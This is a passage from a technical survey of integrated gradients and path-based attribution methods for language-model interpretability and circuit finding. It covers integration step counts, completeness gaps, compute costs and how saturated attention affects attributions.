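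In both settings, Arora and colleagues tested circuits by replacing the excluded nodes' activations with their averages. The scores and the test therefore used different reference states. A node that has the same value for both members of every pair scores zero and is left out of the circuit. If that value varies from pair to pair, however, replacing it with an average can still damage the model's answers.

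### Points between embeddings

IG evaluates the model at blended embeddings between a baseline and an input, and these correspond to no word. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may be weak evidence of how it handles text.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight path with one that passes closer to the embeddings of real words. Starting from the input word, their method searches the nearest words in the vocabulary for an anchor. One version chooses the word whose embedding needs the smallest adjustment to put every coordinate between its values at the input and the baseline. The adjusted embedding becomes a point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. Because the steps are unequal, the method multiplies each gradient by the change to the next point before summing the results.

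"Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models" compares discretized IG with ordinary IG on DistilBERT, RoBERTa and BERT, three models of the same family, each fine-tuned separately on three sets of film reviews. With padding as the baseline, discretized IG beat ordinary IG in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Human annotators also ranked its explanations as better justifications of the predictions, although a convincing explanation may not describe what the model did.

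The evidence that closeness to real words caused the gain is weaker. Across the nine combinations, distance from real words had an average correlation of only 0.32 with one of the quality measures. On the IMDB dataset, choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary achieved most of the improvement.

Enguehard pointed out that ordinary IG blends all the words with the baseline at once, so the whole sentence may have lost or changed its meaning halfway along the path. Sequential IG blends one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. The baseline for each word is the original sentence with only that word replaced by the mask token.

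The table shows results on SST-2, one of the film-review datasets. Each figure is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class after deleting the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores, so higher is better.

| Model | Baseline token | Ordinary IG | Discretized IG | Sequential IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Padding | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.466 |
| DistilBERT | Mask | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
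| RoBERTa | Padding | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.398 |
| RoBERTa | Mask | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
| BERT | Padding | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| BERT | Mask | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |

Switching the baseline from the padding token to the mask token improved ordinary IG more than discretizing the path did. With the mask token, ordinary IG beat discretized IG on this measure in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Sequential IG did best in seven of the nine, and on SST-2 its results hardly depended on the choice of token.

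Enguehard also reports log-odds, a measure that replaces the top words instead of deleting them. Those results are harder to compare between the padding and mask tokens. Gradient times input uses no baseline, yet its log-odds on BERT changed from −0.454 in the padding results to −0.263 in the mask results, which suggests that the test itself changed. Sturmfels and colleagues had found a similar problem with images, where a blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

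Masking each word in turn would give the same ranking of words as sequential IG, apart from the approximation error in the integral, with one forward pass per word and no gradients. By completeness, a word's total attribution in sequential IG is F(x) minus the output with that word masked. Enguehard then divides all the totals in a sentence by a common factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. On 2,000 IMDB reviews, sequential IG took about five days for BERT.

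This also means that sequential IG, like activation patching, handles redundant evidence poorly. If two words supplied the two features in the earlier example, and either feature alone kept a head nearly saturated, sequential IG would give each word about 0.053, compared with 0.750 when both move together.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, propose another curved path that stays close to real words. They report better results than existing methods on almost all their measures for sentiment and question answering. Enguehard's results are a reason to check whether such an advantage holds with a different baseline token.

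Using a matched corrupted prompt as the baseline reduces the problem without a curved path. Most tokens are the same in both prompts, so their embeddings stay fixed at those of real words, and only the changed token's embedding passes through artificial points.

### What completeness cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions can be useless for predicting how a model responds to changes near an input. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies two conditions, as IG does. The first is completeness, relative to the average baseline output if there are several baselines. The second is a form of linearity, which requires that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

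The theorem makes two assumptions:

- the baseline can take values outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about
- the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can

Then for any local behaviour and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and an attribution for the feature equal to that number. Any test that uses the attribution to tell two local behaviours apart therefore does no better than guessing on at least some models in the class.

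An integrated gradients attribution does not show whether a small increase in a variable would raise the output. Suppose a model has one variable, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal F(1) − F(0), say 5. This difference can be the same for two models even if the output of one is rising at 1 and the output of the other is falling, so both would receive an attribution of 5.

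The two-token head behaves the same way. With a baseline of equal scores, IG attributes 0.4997 of the weight on A to the score difference of 8. Lowering that difference to 7 changes the weight by less than 0.001. For questions about such small changes, the single gradient gives the right answer and IG does not. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes.

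Their experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and used attributions to predict how the output would change when one feature moved by up to 10 per cent of its range. IG did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Setting the baseline to each feature's minimum generally worked better than setting it to zero, but both were often no better than chance. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images. The networks were small, and none was a language model.

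With matched prompts, we usually want to know what happens when the model receives the corrupted value, so we use that value as the baseline. A neighbourhood large enough to contain the baseline violates the theorem's first assumption, so the theorem no longer applies. By completeness, the attributions still sum to F(x) − F(b), the exact effect of changing all the variables that differ between the prompts. If only one variable differs, its attribution equals that effect.

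The effect of changing one variable among several is still undetermined. For example, three different functions of two variables can all rise from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1).

| Function | IG for each variable | Fall in output if one variable returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ (both are needed) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 (each adds half) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ (either is enough) | 0.5 | 0 |

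The attributions are identical, but the effect of patching one variable ranges from no change to the full change. With a corrupted prompt as the baseline, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to changing all the variables together, but the attributions are still a poor guide to the effect of changing one. The theorem also applies again when someone uses the attributions to predict the effect of a small adjustment to an activation.

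Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then querying the model. This can take many queries when the changes are small and their form is unknown. They estimate that checking ten features for an effect, and detecting it more than 90 per cent of the time, takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. A matched prompt gives each part a single alternative value, so one patched forward pass is enough to find the effect of changing that part.

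## Choosing the number of steps and counting the cost

A program approximates IG's integral by averaging the gradient at m points on the path. If the points are too far apart, they can miss the steep part of a softmax even though the path crosses it. The number of points needed depends mainly on how far the attention scores move between neighbouring points. The computation each point requires depends on whether one pass through the model can be used for every component or only one.

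### Where to put the points

Three rules are common for a path split into m equal intervals:

- The right-endpoint rule takes the gradient at the end of each interval, at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. It includes the actual input and leaves out the baseline.
- The midpoint rule takes the gradient in the middle of each interval, at α = 1/(2m), 3/(2m) and so on. It also needs m gradients.
- The trapezoidal rule uses both ends of every interval, which takes m + 1 gradients. The two ends of the path count half as much as the other points.

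Sundararajan et al. and Hanna et al. use the right-endpoint rule. When the score difference d in the two-token head rises from 0 to 8, five steps put the points at 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8. The gradients there are 0.1398, 0.0376, 0.0081, 0.0017 and 0.0003. Multiplying their sum by the spacing of 1.6 gives 0.300, although the true change is 0.4997. The rule underestimates the change because the gradient is largest at the start of the path, where the rule puts no point.

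The midpoint rule gives 0.4996 with the same number of gradients. *What Drives Representation Steering?* chose it for EAP-IG because its error shrinks as 1/m², compared with 1/m for an endpoint rule, with no extra computation. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) adds that the function and the path must be smooth enough. For a saturating head, that means the intervals must be short compared with the steep part of the softmax. The table shows the results for five intervals when they are short and when they aren't.

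| Path of the score difference | True change in the weight on A | Right-endpoint | Midpoint | Trapezoidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0.4997 | 0.300 | 0.4996 | 0.4997 |
| −8 to 8 | 0.9993 | 0.947 | 1.051 | 0.947 |
| −30 to 30 | 1.0000 | 0.059 | 3.000 | 0.059 |

The midpoint rule has no advantage on the second path and overestimates the change threefold on the third. The right-endpoint and trapezoidal sums differ by half the spacing times the difference between the gradients at the two ends of the path. When the head is equally saturated at both ends, those gradients are equal and the two sums agree.

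### Spacing in score units

On the path from −8 to 8, the right-endpoint rule gives 2.00 with two steps, 0.65 with three, 1.14 with four and 0.95 with five. The rule overestimates the integral when the number of steps is even, because one point lands on d = 0, where the gradient peaks, and that gradient is applied to a whole interval. An odd number of steps puts the points on either side of the peak, so the rule underestimates the integral. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of the path gives only 0.005, because the head is saturated at both.

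On the path from −30 to 30, five steps are 12 apart. The points nearest the peak are at −6 and 6, where the gradient has fallen to 0.0025, so the sum is 0.06. Ten steps give 1.53, twenty give 1.04 and forty give 1.00.

What these cases have in common is the distance between neighbouring points, measured in score units. For a path that crosses the whole sigmoid, the worst error for each spacing is as follows:

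| Distance between points | Largest error, as a share of the true change |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 12 | 200% |

A spacing of about 3 in the score difference therefore keeps the error below 5 per cent. This takes 6 steps if the score difference changes by 16 and 20 steps if it changes by 60, so the number of steps alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

The textbook error bound also depends on spacing. *Quantum Box-Muller Transform* (2026) derives a form in which the midpoint rule's error is at most about L s²/24 times the largest second derivative of the integrand, where L is the path length and s is the spacing. The integrand here is the sigmoid's slope, whose second derivative never exceeds 1/8 in size, so the bound is L s²/192. On the path from 0 to 8 this gives 0.107, more than a thousand times the actual error, so the bound is too loose for choosing m.

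In a real model the score differences aren't known in advance, but every forward pass along the path computes the attention weights. If a head's weight on a token jumps from 0.02 to 0.98 between neighbouring points, the score difference has changed by about 7.8 and the estimate for that head is unreliable. Comparing only the two ends of the path isn't enough for EAP-IG, because it blends embeddings at a constant rate and most of the change in later layers' scores can happen within one short stretch. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, choose the positions of the points to reduce the error instead of spacing them evenly.

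### The completeness gap

Exact IG attributions sum to F(x) − F(b). The completeness gap is the sum of the computed attributions minus that difference. Once the attributions are computed, finding the gap requires only the outputs at the two ends of the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the gap and increasing the number of steps, m, if it isn't close to zero.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the size of the gap equals the error of the numerical integral. Let h(α) be the output at the point α on the path, as before. The computed attributions add up to the average of h′ at the m points, and F(x) − F(b) is the integral of h′. In the first row of the table above, the right-endpoint rule leaves a gap of −0.2, or 40 per cent of the true change.

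The result applies only to the total, and errors in individual attributions can cancel. Suppose the output is the weight on A in one head minus the weight on A in another, and both score differences go from −30 to 30. The true attributions are 1 and −1. Five right-endpoint steps give 0.06 and −0.06, but the gap between their sum and the change in output is exactly zero. Such cancellation is a realistic concern in language models, where some heads make the right answer less likely.

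A small gap can also be due to chance, since the estimates above swing from one side of the true value to the other as m grows. Doubling m and checking that the gap and the individual attributions barely change is a safer test. With the right-endpoint rule, the new points include all the old ones, so going from 10 steps to 20 takes only 10 new gradients. The midpoint rule takes 20, because none of the old points can be reused.

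The total to compare with depends on the method. For ATTATTR, it is the effect of removing a layer's attention; for ACC++, the rise from equal attention; and for IG on sparse features, the effect of patching a whole sublayer.

EAP-IG has no such total for its edges as a whole, because the activations inside the model don't change at a constant rate along its path. A gap there wouldn't show whether the step count was too low.

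A partial check is still possible because the embeddings do move at a constant rate, so the chain rule guarantees completeness for the edges that leave them. GPT-2 Small has 445 of these edges, and with enough steps their scores should sum to the loss on the corrupted prompt minus the loss on the clean one. The procedure already computes all of these numbers. Like any completeness check, this one can miss errors that cancel, and it doesn't show that the other edges have accurate scores.

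### Step counts in practice

Working with models other than transformers, Sundararajan and colleagues advised in 2017 using 20 to 300 steps, which they found enough to bring the total attribution within 5 per cent of its exact value. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because the network was highly nonlinear.

Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, measured the gap for BERT and RoBERTa, each in two sizes, on three text-classification datasets. They drew 100 texts for each combination of model and dataset and recorded the first step count at which the gap fell to 5 per cent. For the larger BERT on news articles, about 60 texts reached that level within 100 steps and 98 within 1,000. In each of the twelve combinations, 95 to 100 texts reached it within 1,000 steps.

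These counts are somewhat optimistic, because the gap could grow again after first reaching 5 per cent. Makino and colleagues found that it rose and fell as they added steps, and for some texts it was still above 700 per cent at 5,000 steps. They traced the problem to gradients that are near zero along most of the path and very large in a narrow stretch. In one example, a run with 270 steps missed a spike that one with 870 steps sampled. A saturating softmax produces such spikes, but they didn't test whether attention was the source. They recommend increasing the step count separately for each text until the gap settles.

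Work on larger models has used similar numbers. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried between 100 and 1,500 steps for attributions to input tokens. The error levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but a Qwen model converged more slowly, so the paper used 1,000 for it. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies IG to a language model's uncertainty, used 512 steps for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five. This took 28 per cent of the gradients that 2,048 steps for every baseline would have required, not counting the trial runs needed to find the five difficult cases.

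Circuit studies use far fewer steps. Hanna and colleagues ran EAP-IG with 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 steps on the indirect object identification, greater-than and gender bias tasks. Two steps gave unfaithful circuits for greater-than. From three steps upwards, the circuits were about equally faithful, and Hanna and colleagues chose five to leave a margin. Other studies have since adopted five steps on their recommendation, including *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025).

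The sweep supports that default less than it appears to. On indirect object identification and gender bias, EAP-IG had no clear advantage over a single gradient, so the number of steps was unlikely to matter much. The sweep left out subject–verb agreement and hypernymy, where averaging helped most.

Hanna and colleagues also tested a Clean-Corrupted baseline, which averages just two gradients, one on the clean prompt and one on the fully corrupted prompt. EAP-IG with five steps beat this baseline on only one of six tasks, subject–verb agreement. The baseline also did better than EAP-IG with two steps, which takes its gradients at the halfway blend and the clean prompt.

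For the two-token head, the endpoint average works only if at least one end of the path is unsaturated. It gives 1.00 on the path from 0 to 8, which is twice the true change but large enough to notice. On the path from −8 to 8, it gives 0.005. The endpoint average's success on five tasks therefore suggests that few of the important heads there were saturated on different tokens in the two prompts. That is plausible for a task such as naming the country of a capital. The capital sits at the same position in both prompts, so a head can keep attending to it while the information it copies changes. The endpoint average is risky on prompts that move a head's attention from one position to another.

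### Why a rough integral can still rank edges

Hanna and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few steps suffice. First, matched prompts are closer together than a photograph and a black image, so the path is shorter. Most heads' attention scores would then change only a little, and five points would be enough for them. Second, finding a circuit doesn't require accurate attribution scores, since EAP-IG's are poor estimates of patching effects.

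The two-token head supports the second explanation. On the path from 0 to 8, a single gradient at the clean prompt underestimates the change by a factor of 186, which can push an important edge out of the circuit. Five right-endpoint steps underestimate it by a factor of 1.7, which changes the edge's rank only if other edges have scores within that factor. Because the head has only two tokens, the same error multiplies the scores of all the edges into its queries and keys, provided everything after the head is linear. Those edges keep their order relative to one another, but they may fall below edges into values or into other heads.

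Averaging over prompts also helps. Suppose a head's score difference always changes by 60, but the place where it crosses zero varies from prompt to prompt. With five steps, the estimate for one prompt can be anywhere from 0.06 to 3.00, depending on how close a point falls to the crossing. If the crossing is equally likely to fall anywhere between two points, these estimates average exactly 1. But prompts built from one template may all cross at nearly the same place, and then the errors don't cancel. Shifting the points by a random amount for each prompt would make the errors cancel again.

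Neither argument helps someone who wants to explain a single prompt or needs the scores as quantities. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measured the different kinds of error separately for an image classifier, using 8 to 512 steps. Even at the smallest step counts, the completeness gap was below 1 per cent of the output difference. At 64 steps, the errors in individual contributions were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution, and for the vast majority of images the lists of top contributions overlapped by more than 0.9 with those at 512 steps. The rankings were not always identical, even though the total was almost exact.

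More steps don't always help with single heads either. Zhang and Wang moved one head at a time from its clean to its corrupted activation and integrated the gradient along that path. The exact integral equals the activation patching effect, so any remaining error is numerical. On John and Mary sentences, 10 steps gave an average error of 3.3 per cent of the range of true effects for GPT-2's five most important heads. For Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3 per cent with 10 steps and 18.5 per cent with 35. Steep stretches narrower than the gap between steps could explain this, but Zhang and Wang don't report the gradients along the path.

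### Counting forward and backward passes

The number of passes differs between methods mainly because some need a separate path for each part of the model. Let F be the computation needed for a forward pass and B the computation needed for a backward pass, which is usually about twice as much. The table counts passes for one pair of prompts, and its last column uses B = 2F. The figures for GPT-2 Small are based on five steps, 144 heads, 32,491 edges and 25 sublayers (the embeddings, 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs).

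| Method | Cost per pair of prompts | Forward passes in GPT-2 Small | Backward passes | Total in units of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2F + B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Average of the two endpoint gradients | 2F + 2B | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| EAP-IG with m steps | (m + 1)F + mB | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| Activation-space IG over K sublayers | (Km + 2)F + KmB | 127 | 125 | 377 |
| IG for each of H heads separately | (Hm + 2)F + HmB | 722 | 720 | 2,162 |
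| Activation patching of every head | (H + 2)F | 146 | 0 | 146 |
| Activation patching of every edge (E edges) | (E + 2)F | 32,493 | 0 | 32,493 |

EAP-IG needs m + 1 forward passes because its last blend is the clean prompt, which it has to run anyway. With midpoints, it needs one more pass. By this count, EAP-IG with five steps takes four times as much computation as EAP. Zhang and Wang measured running times that differ by a factor of about three.

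Activation-space IG is Marks and colleagues' method for sparse features. They also score the residual stream after every layer. In GPT-2 Small, that would raise K from 25 to 37, so ten steps would take 370 backward passes. Starting each pass at the interpolated sublayer can save roughly half the computation, since nothing before that sublayer changes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, found EAP-IG best on average. The activation-space version was competitive on one of the benchmark's two faithfulness measures but took longer to run.

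AutoCircuit, a circuit-finding library, interpolates all the nodes in the same pass, which avoids the multiplication by K. The nodes then interfere with one another, and Hanna and colleagues found that this version did worse than EAP-IG on every task except indirect object identification.

Running IG on one head at a time makes little sense if you only want the head's total effect. One patched forward pass gives that effect exactly, whereas IG approximates it with m forward and m backward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that per-head IG takes about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters, and patching every head would take a small fraction of that. Per-head IG is useful only for dividing a head's effect further, for example among the dimensions of its output.

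Integrated gradients takes less compute than patching when one path can be used to attribute thousands of units. In Gemma-2 2B, patching every residual-stream feature that differs between two prompts takes between 10,700 and 31,100 forward passes. With an SAE after each of the model's 26 layers, activation-space IG with ten steps takes 262 forward and 260 backward passes, however many features the SAEs have. Counting each backward pass as two forward passes, this is equivalent to 782 forward passes, so patching takes 14 to 40 times as much compute.

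Extra steps add almost no computation when the path covers only a softmax, as in ACC++. Franco and colleagues' formula is linear in the candidates' contributions, so a program can average the softmax derivatives over all the steps and then multiply the result by the contributions once. With their 64 steps, the spacing stays below 1 for any score difference up to 64, so there is little reason to use fewer.

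### Memory and batching

The gradients at different points don't depend on one another, so a program can run all m blends as one batch, as Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, or one after another. A single batch keeps a GPU busier and usually finishes sooner, but it takes about m times as much memory for activations, because the backward pass needs the activations stored during the forward pass. The total arithmetic is the same either way. Large models and long prompts often require splitting the steps into smaller batches.

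EAP-IG's own storage doesn't have to grow with m. The difference between a node's clean and corrupted outputs is the same at every step, so after each backward pass a program can take the dot products of these differences with the gradients, add them to a running score for each edge, and discard the gradients. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, the differences for all 157 node outputs take up about 10 megabytes at 4 bytes per number. The gradients at the 445 node inputs take up another 27 megabytes, and the program can reuse that space at every step.

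Scoring the edges is seldom the slowest part of finding a circuit. On GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang scored the edges with EAP-IG in about five seconds, but testing the resulting circuits at ten sizes took 12 to 24 minutes. Hanna and colleagues also found that faithfulness tests were the slowest step on larger models. Using 50 steps instead of 5 would add less than a minute to the GPT-2 run, so it is worth checking whether the ranking depends on the step count.

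## Saturation that remains along the path

A path from baseline to input often includes stretches where the output hardly changes. Using more steps lets us measure these stretches more accurately but doesn't remove them. If all the gradients in a stretch are close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the scores and only wastes steps. If the gradients are large but their effects on the output cancel, the stretch can add more to individual scores than the part of the path where the output changed.

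### Tiny gradients and cancelling gradients

A saturated softmax produces tiny gradients. Exact IG handles them correctly, and placing the integration points closer together in the steep part of the path fixes any numerical error.

Cancellation needs at least two variables. Suppose the output is

F = min(4x₃, 1) + 3(x₁ − x₂)

and all three variables rise from 0 to 1. On the straight path x₁ = x₂, so the last term is always zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 in the first quarter of the path and then stays flat. But the gradient for x₁ is 3 and the gradient for x₂ is −3 at every point.

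| Variable | IG from the first quarter | IG from the flat remainder | Total IG | Fall in output if this variable alone returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ | −0.75 | −2.25 | −3 | −3 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | |

Most of the credit for x₁ and x₂ comes from the stretch where the output is constant. Each score equals the effect of resetting that variable, so this credit isn't noise. Discarding the flat stretch would make x₃ look like the most important variable, although resetting x₁ changes the output three times as much as resetting x₃ does.

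If the last term is instead a ripple, 0.03 sin(100(x₁ − x₂)), its gradients on the path are still 3 and −3, so IG gives the same scores. But the ripple never exceeds 0.03 in size, and resetting x₁ changes the output by only about 0.015, so here the scores are noise for almost any practical purpose.

The two functions have identical values and gradients everywhere on the straight path, so reweighting those gradients cannot distinguish them. A path that raises x₁ first and x₂ second can, because it still gives 3 and −3 for the linear term but about −0.015 and 0.015 for the ripple. Resetting one variable and rerunning the model also distinguishes them.

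Attention can produce cancelling gradients without being saturated. If the scores of A and B both rise from 0 to 8, the head's weights stay at 0.5 throughout. The gradient of A's weight is 0.25 for A's score and −0.25 for B's, so IG attributes 2 to A's score and −2 to B's. Resetting A's score alone to 0 would lower A's weight by only 0.4997, so IG overstates the effect about fourfold.

### Measurements on image classifiers

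Miglani and colleagues measured how much the flat part of the path contributes in three convolutional image classifiers, using 2,500 ImageNet photographs and 200 steps. They split each path at the first point where the score for the correct label had completed 90 per cent of its total rise, and computed separate attributions for the two parts. By completeness, the attributions from the later, saturated part add up to 10 per cent of the change in output.

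They compared the sizes of the attributions, regardless of sign, using the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared attributions. They also tested how well each set of attributions ranked the pixels. The test deletes pixels once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, then measures the area between the two curves of the classifier's output. A larger area means a better ranking.

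| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the path before the split | 28% | 38% | 49% |
| Norm of the saturated part divided by norm of the unsaturated part | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Ranking quality, whole path | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Ranking quality, unsaturated part only | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Ranking quality, saturated part only | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

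The saturated part dominated the attributions even though it accounted for little of the output. In Inception-v3, the ordinary IG attributions had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with those from the saturated part and 0.63 with those from the unsaturated part. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two sets of attributions are proportional.)

Miglani and colleagues explain this by the length of the saturated part, where individual gradients are smaller but there are more of them. That fits Inception-v3, where the saturated part is about 2.6 times as long as the other. It fits VGG-19 less well, because the two parts are almost equally long but the norm is still 1.7 times as large in the saturated part.

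Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, give a further reason. Gradients at different points on the path tend to point in similar directions, so they accumulate instead of averaging out. In one of their examples, the output's slope along the path is near zero over the last 70 per cent of the path, but the gradients remain large. They attribute such gradients to the classifier giving much higher or lower scores to images very close to the path. This resembles the ripple more than the linear term.

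The deletion test also suggests that much of the saturated part was noise. If its large scores had reflected real effects, deleting the highest-scoring pixels should have lowered the output sharply. But the test removes a tenth of the image at a time, so it doesn't measure the effect of any single pixel.

These classifiers have no attention heads, and Miglani and colleagues measured the output before the final softmax. They point out that including the softmax would shrink the gradients wherever the predicted probability is close to 1. Similarly, a saturated head shrinks gradients that pass through its scores, but gradients that reach the output through its values or other components can still be large and cancel out.

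### Four remedies for image models

Miglani and colleagues propose **Split IG**, which uses only the unsaturated part of the path. It needs no new computation beyond finding the split. It improved the rankings in all three classifiers and made the attributions less sensitive to small changes in the image. However, the attributions now add up to only 90 per cent of the change in output, and Split IG discards real effects along with noise. In the example with the linear term, the split comes at 22.5 per cent of the path, and the scores become 0.675, −0.675 and 0.9.

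**Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG)** avoids a sharp cutoff. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiply each gradient by the slope of the output at that point on the path:

IDG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i × h′(α) dα

where h(α) is again the output at the point α of the way along the path. A flat stretch has h′ = 0 and so contributes nothing, however large its gradients are. IDG gives the three variables in the linear example 3, −3 and 4, so x₃ again comes out on top.

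IDG does not preserve completeness, although Walker and colleagues argue that it does. If F(x) = x, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises by 2 but the IDG score is 4. In general, the scores add up to the integral of h′(α)², so doubling the output quadruples every score, and a stretch of the path where the output falls adds to the total instead of reducing it. IDG scores can rank features, but they don't measure how much of the output each feature accounts for.

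Walker and colleagues tested IDG on 5,000 ImageNet images, using three classifiers and four measures, and it beat IG, Split IG and Guided IG in all twelve comparisons. They also placed more steps where the output changes fastest, and tested how much of the gain came from that alone. The insertion score below is measured by adding pixels to a blurred image in order of attribution, and the deletion score by removing them.

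| Method on ResNet-101 | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, evenly spaced steps | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| IG, steps placed where the output changes | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| IDG, evenly spaced steps | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| IDG, steps placed where the output changes | 0.586 | 0.110 |

Adjusting the placement of steps in ordinary IG closed more than half the gap between IG and IDG with evenly spaced steps, without changing what IG is meant to measure. Walker and colleagues nevertheless call this effect minor.

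**Guided IG** changes the path. At each step, Kapishnikov and colleagues take the pixels that haven't reached their final values and move only the tenth with the smallest gradients towards the input, leaving those with large gradients until later. They multiply each pixel's gradient by its change in value on that step, so completeness still holds.

The path now depends on the model, which has two drawbacks. A program can't compute the steps for one input in parallel, because each step depends on the gradients at the previous one. Adding the attributions for two functions also no longer gives the attributions for their sum, since each function would produce its own path. Guided IG doesn't solve the ripple example either, because the gradients for x₁ and x₂ always have the same size there, so the rule moves both variables together.

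Moving the features with small gradients first is particularly risky for attention. Suppose two features each go from 0 to 1 between baseline and input. One adds 2 to the score difference in the two-token head and the other adds 6.

| Feature | Adds to score difference | IG | Guided IG | Fall in weight on A if removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 0.125 | 0.381 | 0.002 |
| Strong | 6 | 0.375 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

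The weak feature always has the smaller gradient, so Guided IG moves it first, while the head is still responsive. By the time the strong feature moves, most of the increase in the weight has already happened. Guided IG therefore gives the weak feature three times as much credit as the strong one, reversing IG's ranking. Kapishnikov and colleagues also describe a version that forces the path back to the straight line at set points, which would reduce the distortion.

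**IG²**, the method of Zhuo and Ge, builds both its path and its baseline. The user supplies a reference input from a different class. Starting from the actual input, the method takes steps that make the network's internal representation more like that of the reference. The end of this path becomes the baseline. As in Guided IG, the method multiplies each gradient by the movement on its own step.

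Completeness then holds relative to the endpoint, which can differ from the reference. Zhuo and Ge give an example with the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1), an input of (3, 3) and a reference of (0, 0). The path ends at (0, 1), where the output is the same as at the reference but the second variable is different. With IG², the user therefore loses control over the comparison. This matters a great deal when a matched corrupted prompt defines the question, but little when the question is why a model classifies a photograph as a Doberman.

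IG² did far better than ordinary IG on ImageNet, with an insertion score of 0.656 against 0.476. It did only slightly better on TREC, a dataset of questions classified by type and the only text dataset that Zhuo and Ge tested. IG² scored 0.942 there, ordinary IG scored 0.937, and averaging over baselines drawn from the data scored 0.940. The large gains on images are therefore weak evidence for similar gains on language.

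### EAP-GP

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, applied the path used in IG² to circuit finding. They first examined EAP-IG on one edge in GPT-2 Small, using the John and Mary task and five steps. The gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. They conclude that the straight path passes through saturated regions and that this makes the scores unreliable.

The finding doesn't establish that conclusion, because image researchers were worried about large gradients that cancel, and gradients near zero can't add noise to a score. They do lower the average. If the gradient is zero over two fifths of the path, leaving out those stretches would raise the edge's score by a factor of 5/3. But if the edge's activation changes at a steady rate, the lower average is correct, because the changes there had no effect. The average is misleading only when the activation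 changes unevenly, which is EAP-IG's known weakness inside the model.

EAP-GP builds its path as follows. Let γ₀ be the clean activation, a′ the corrupted one and G(γ) the model's output when the activation is γ. Each step moves in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance between the current output and the corrupted output:

g_j = gradient of ‖G(γ_j) − G(a′)‖² with respect to γ_j

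γ_{j+1} = γ_j − g_j / ‖g_j‖

Apart from a sign convention, the score of the edge from u to v is

EAP-GP(u→v) = (a′_u − a_u) · (1/k) Σ_j ∂L/∂r_v at γ_j, for j = 1 to k

This is the EAP-IG formula with gradients taken at different points. Zhang and colleagues use k = 5 and the same greedy search as Hanna and colleagues to select edges.

### Does the path reach the corrupted activation?

The update rule does not ensure that the path ends at the corrupted activation, although Zhang and colleagues state that the path ends there. Dividing the gradient by its length gives every step a length of 1, so five steps can never get further than 5 from the clean activation, however far away the corrupted one is. If the corrupted activation is very close, the path overshoots it. The target is also the corrupted output, which many different activations can produce.

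Adding steps in EAP-GP makes the path longer, whereas in EAP-IG it samples the same line more finely. Zhang and colleagues found that faithfulness sometimes fell with more than five steps. They suggest that the normalised steps grow as the gradient shrinks, but by their formula the steps stay the same length. Fixed-length steps could still explain the oscillation they describe, because a path made of such steps can't settle near its target.

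A more serious difficulty for saturated attention is that the path starts at the clean prompt and its direction depends on gradients. A saturated head has almost no gradient there, so the gradients do little to steer the path in a direction that would redirect the head.

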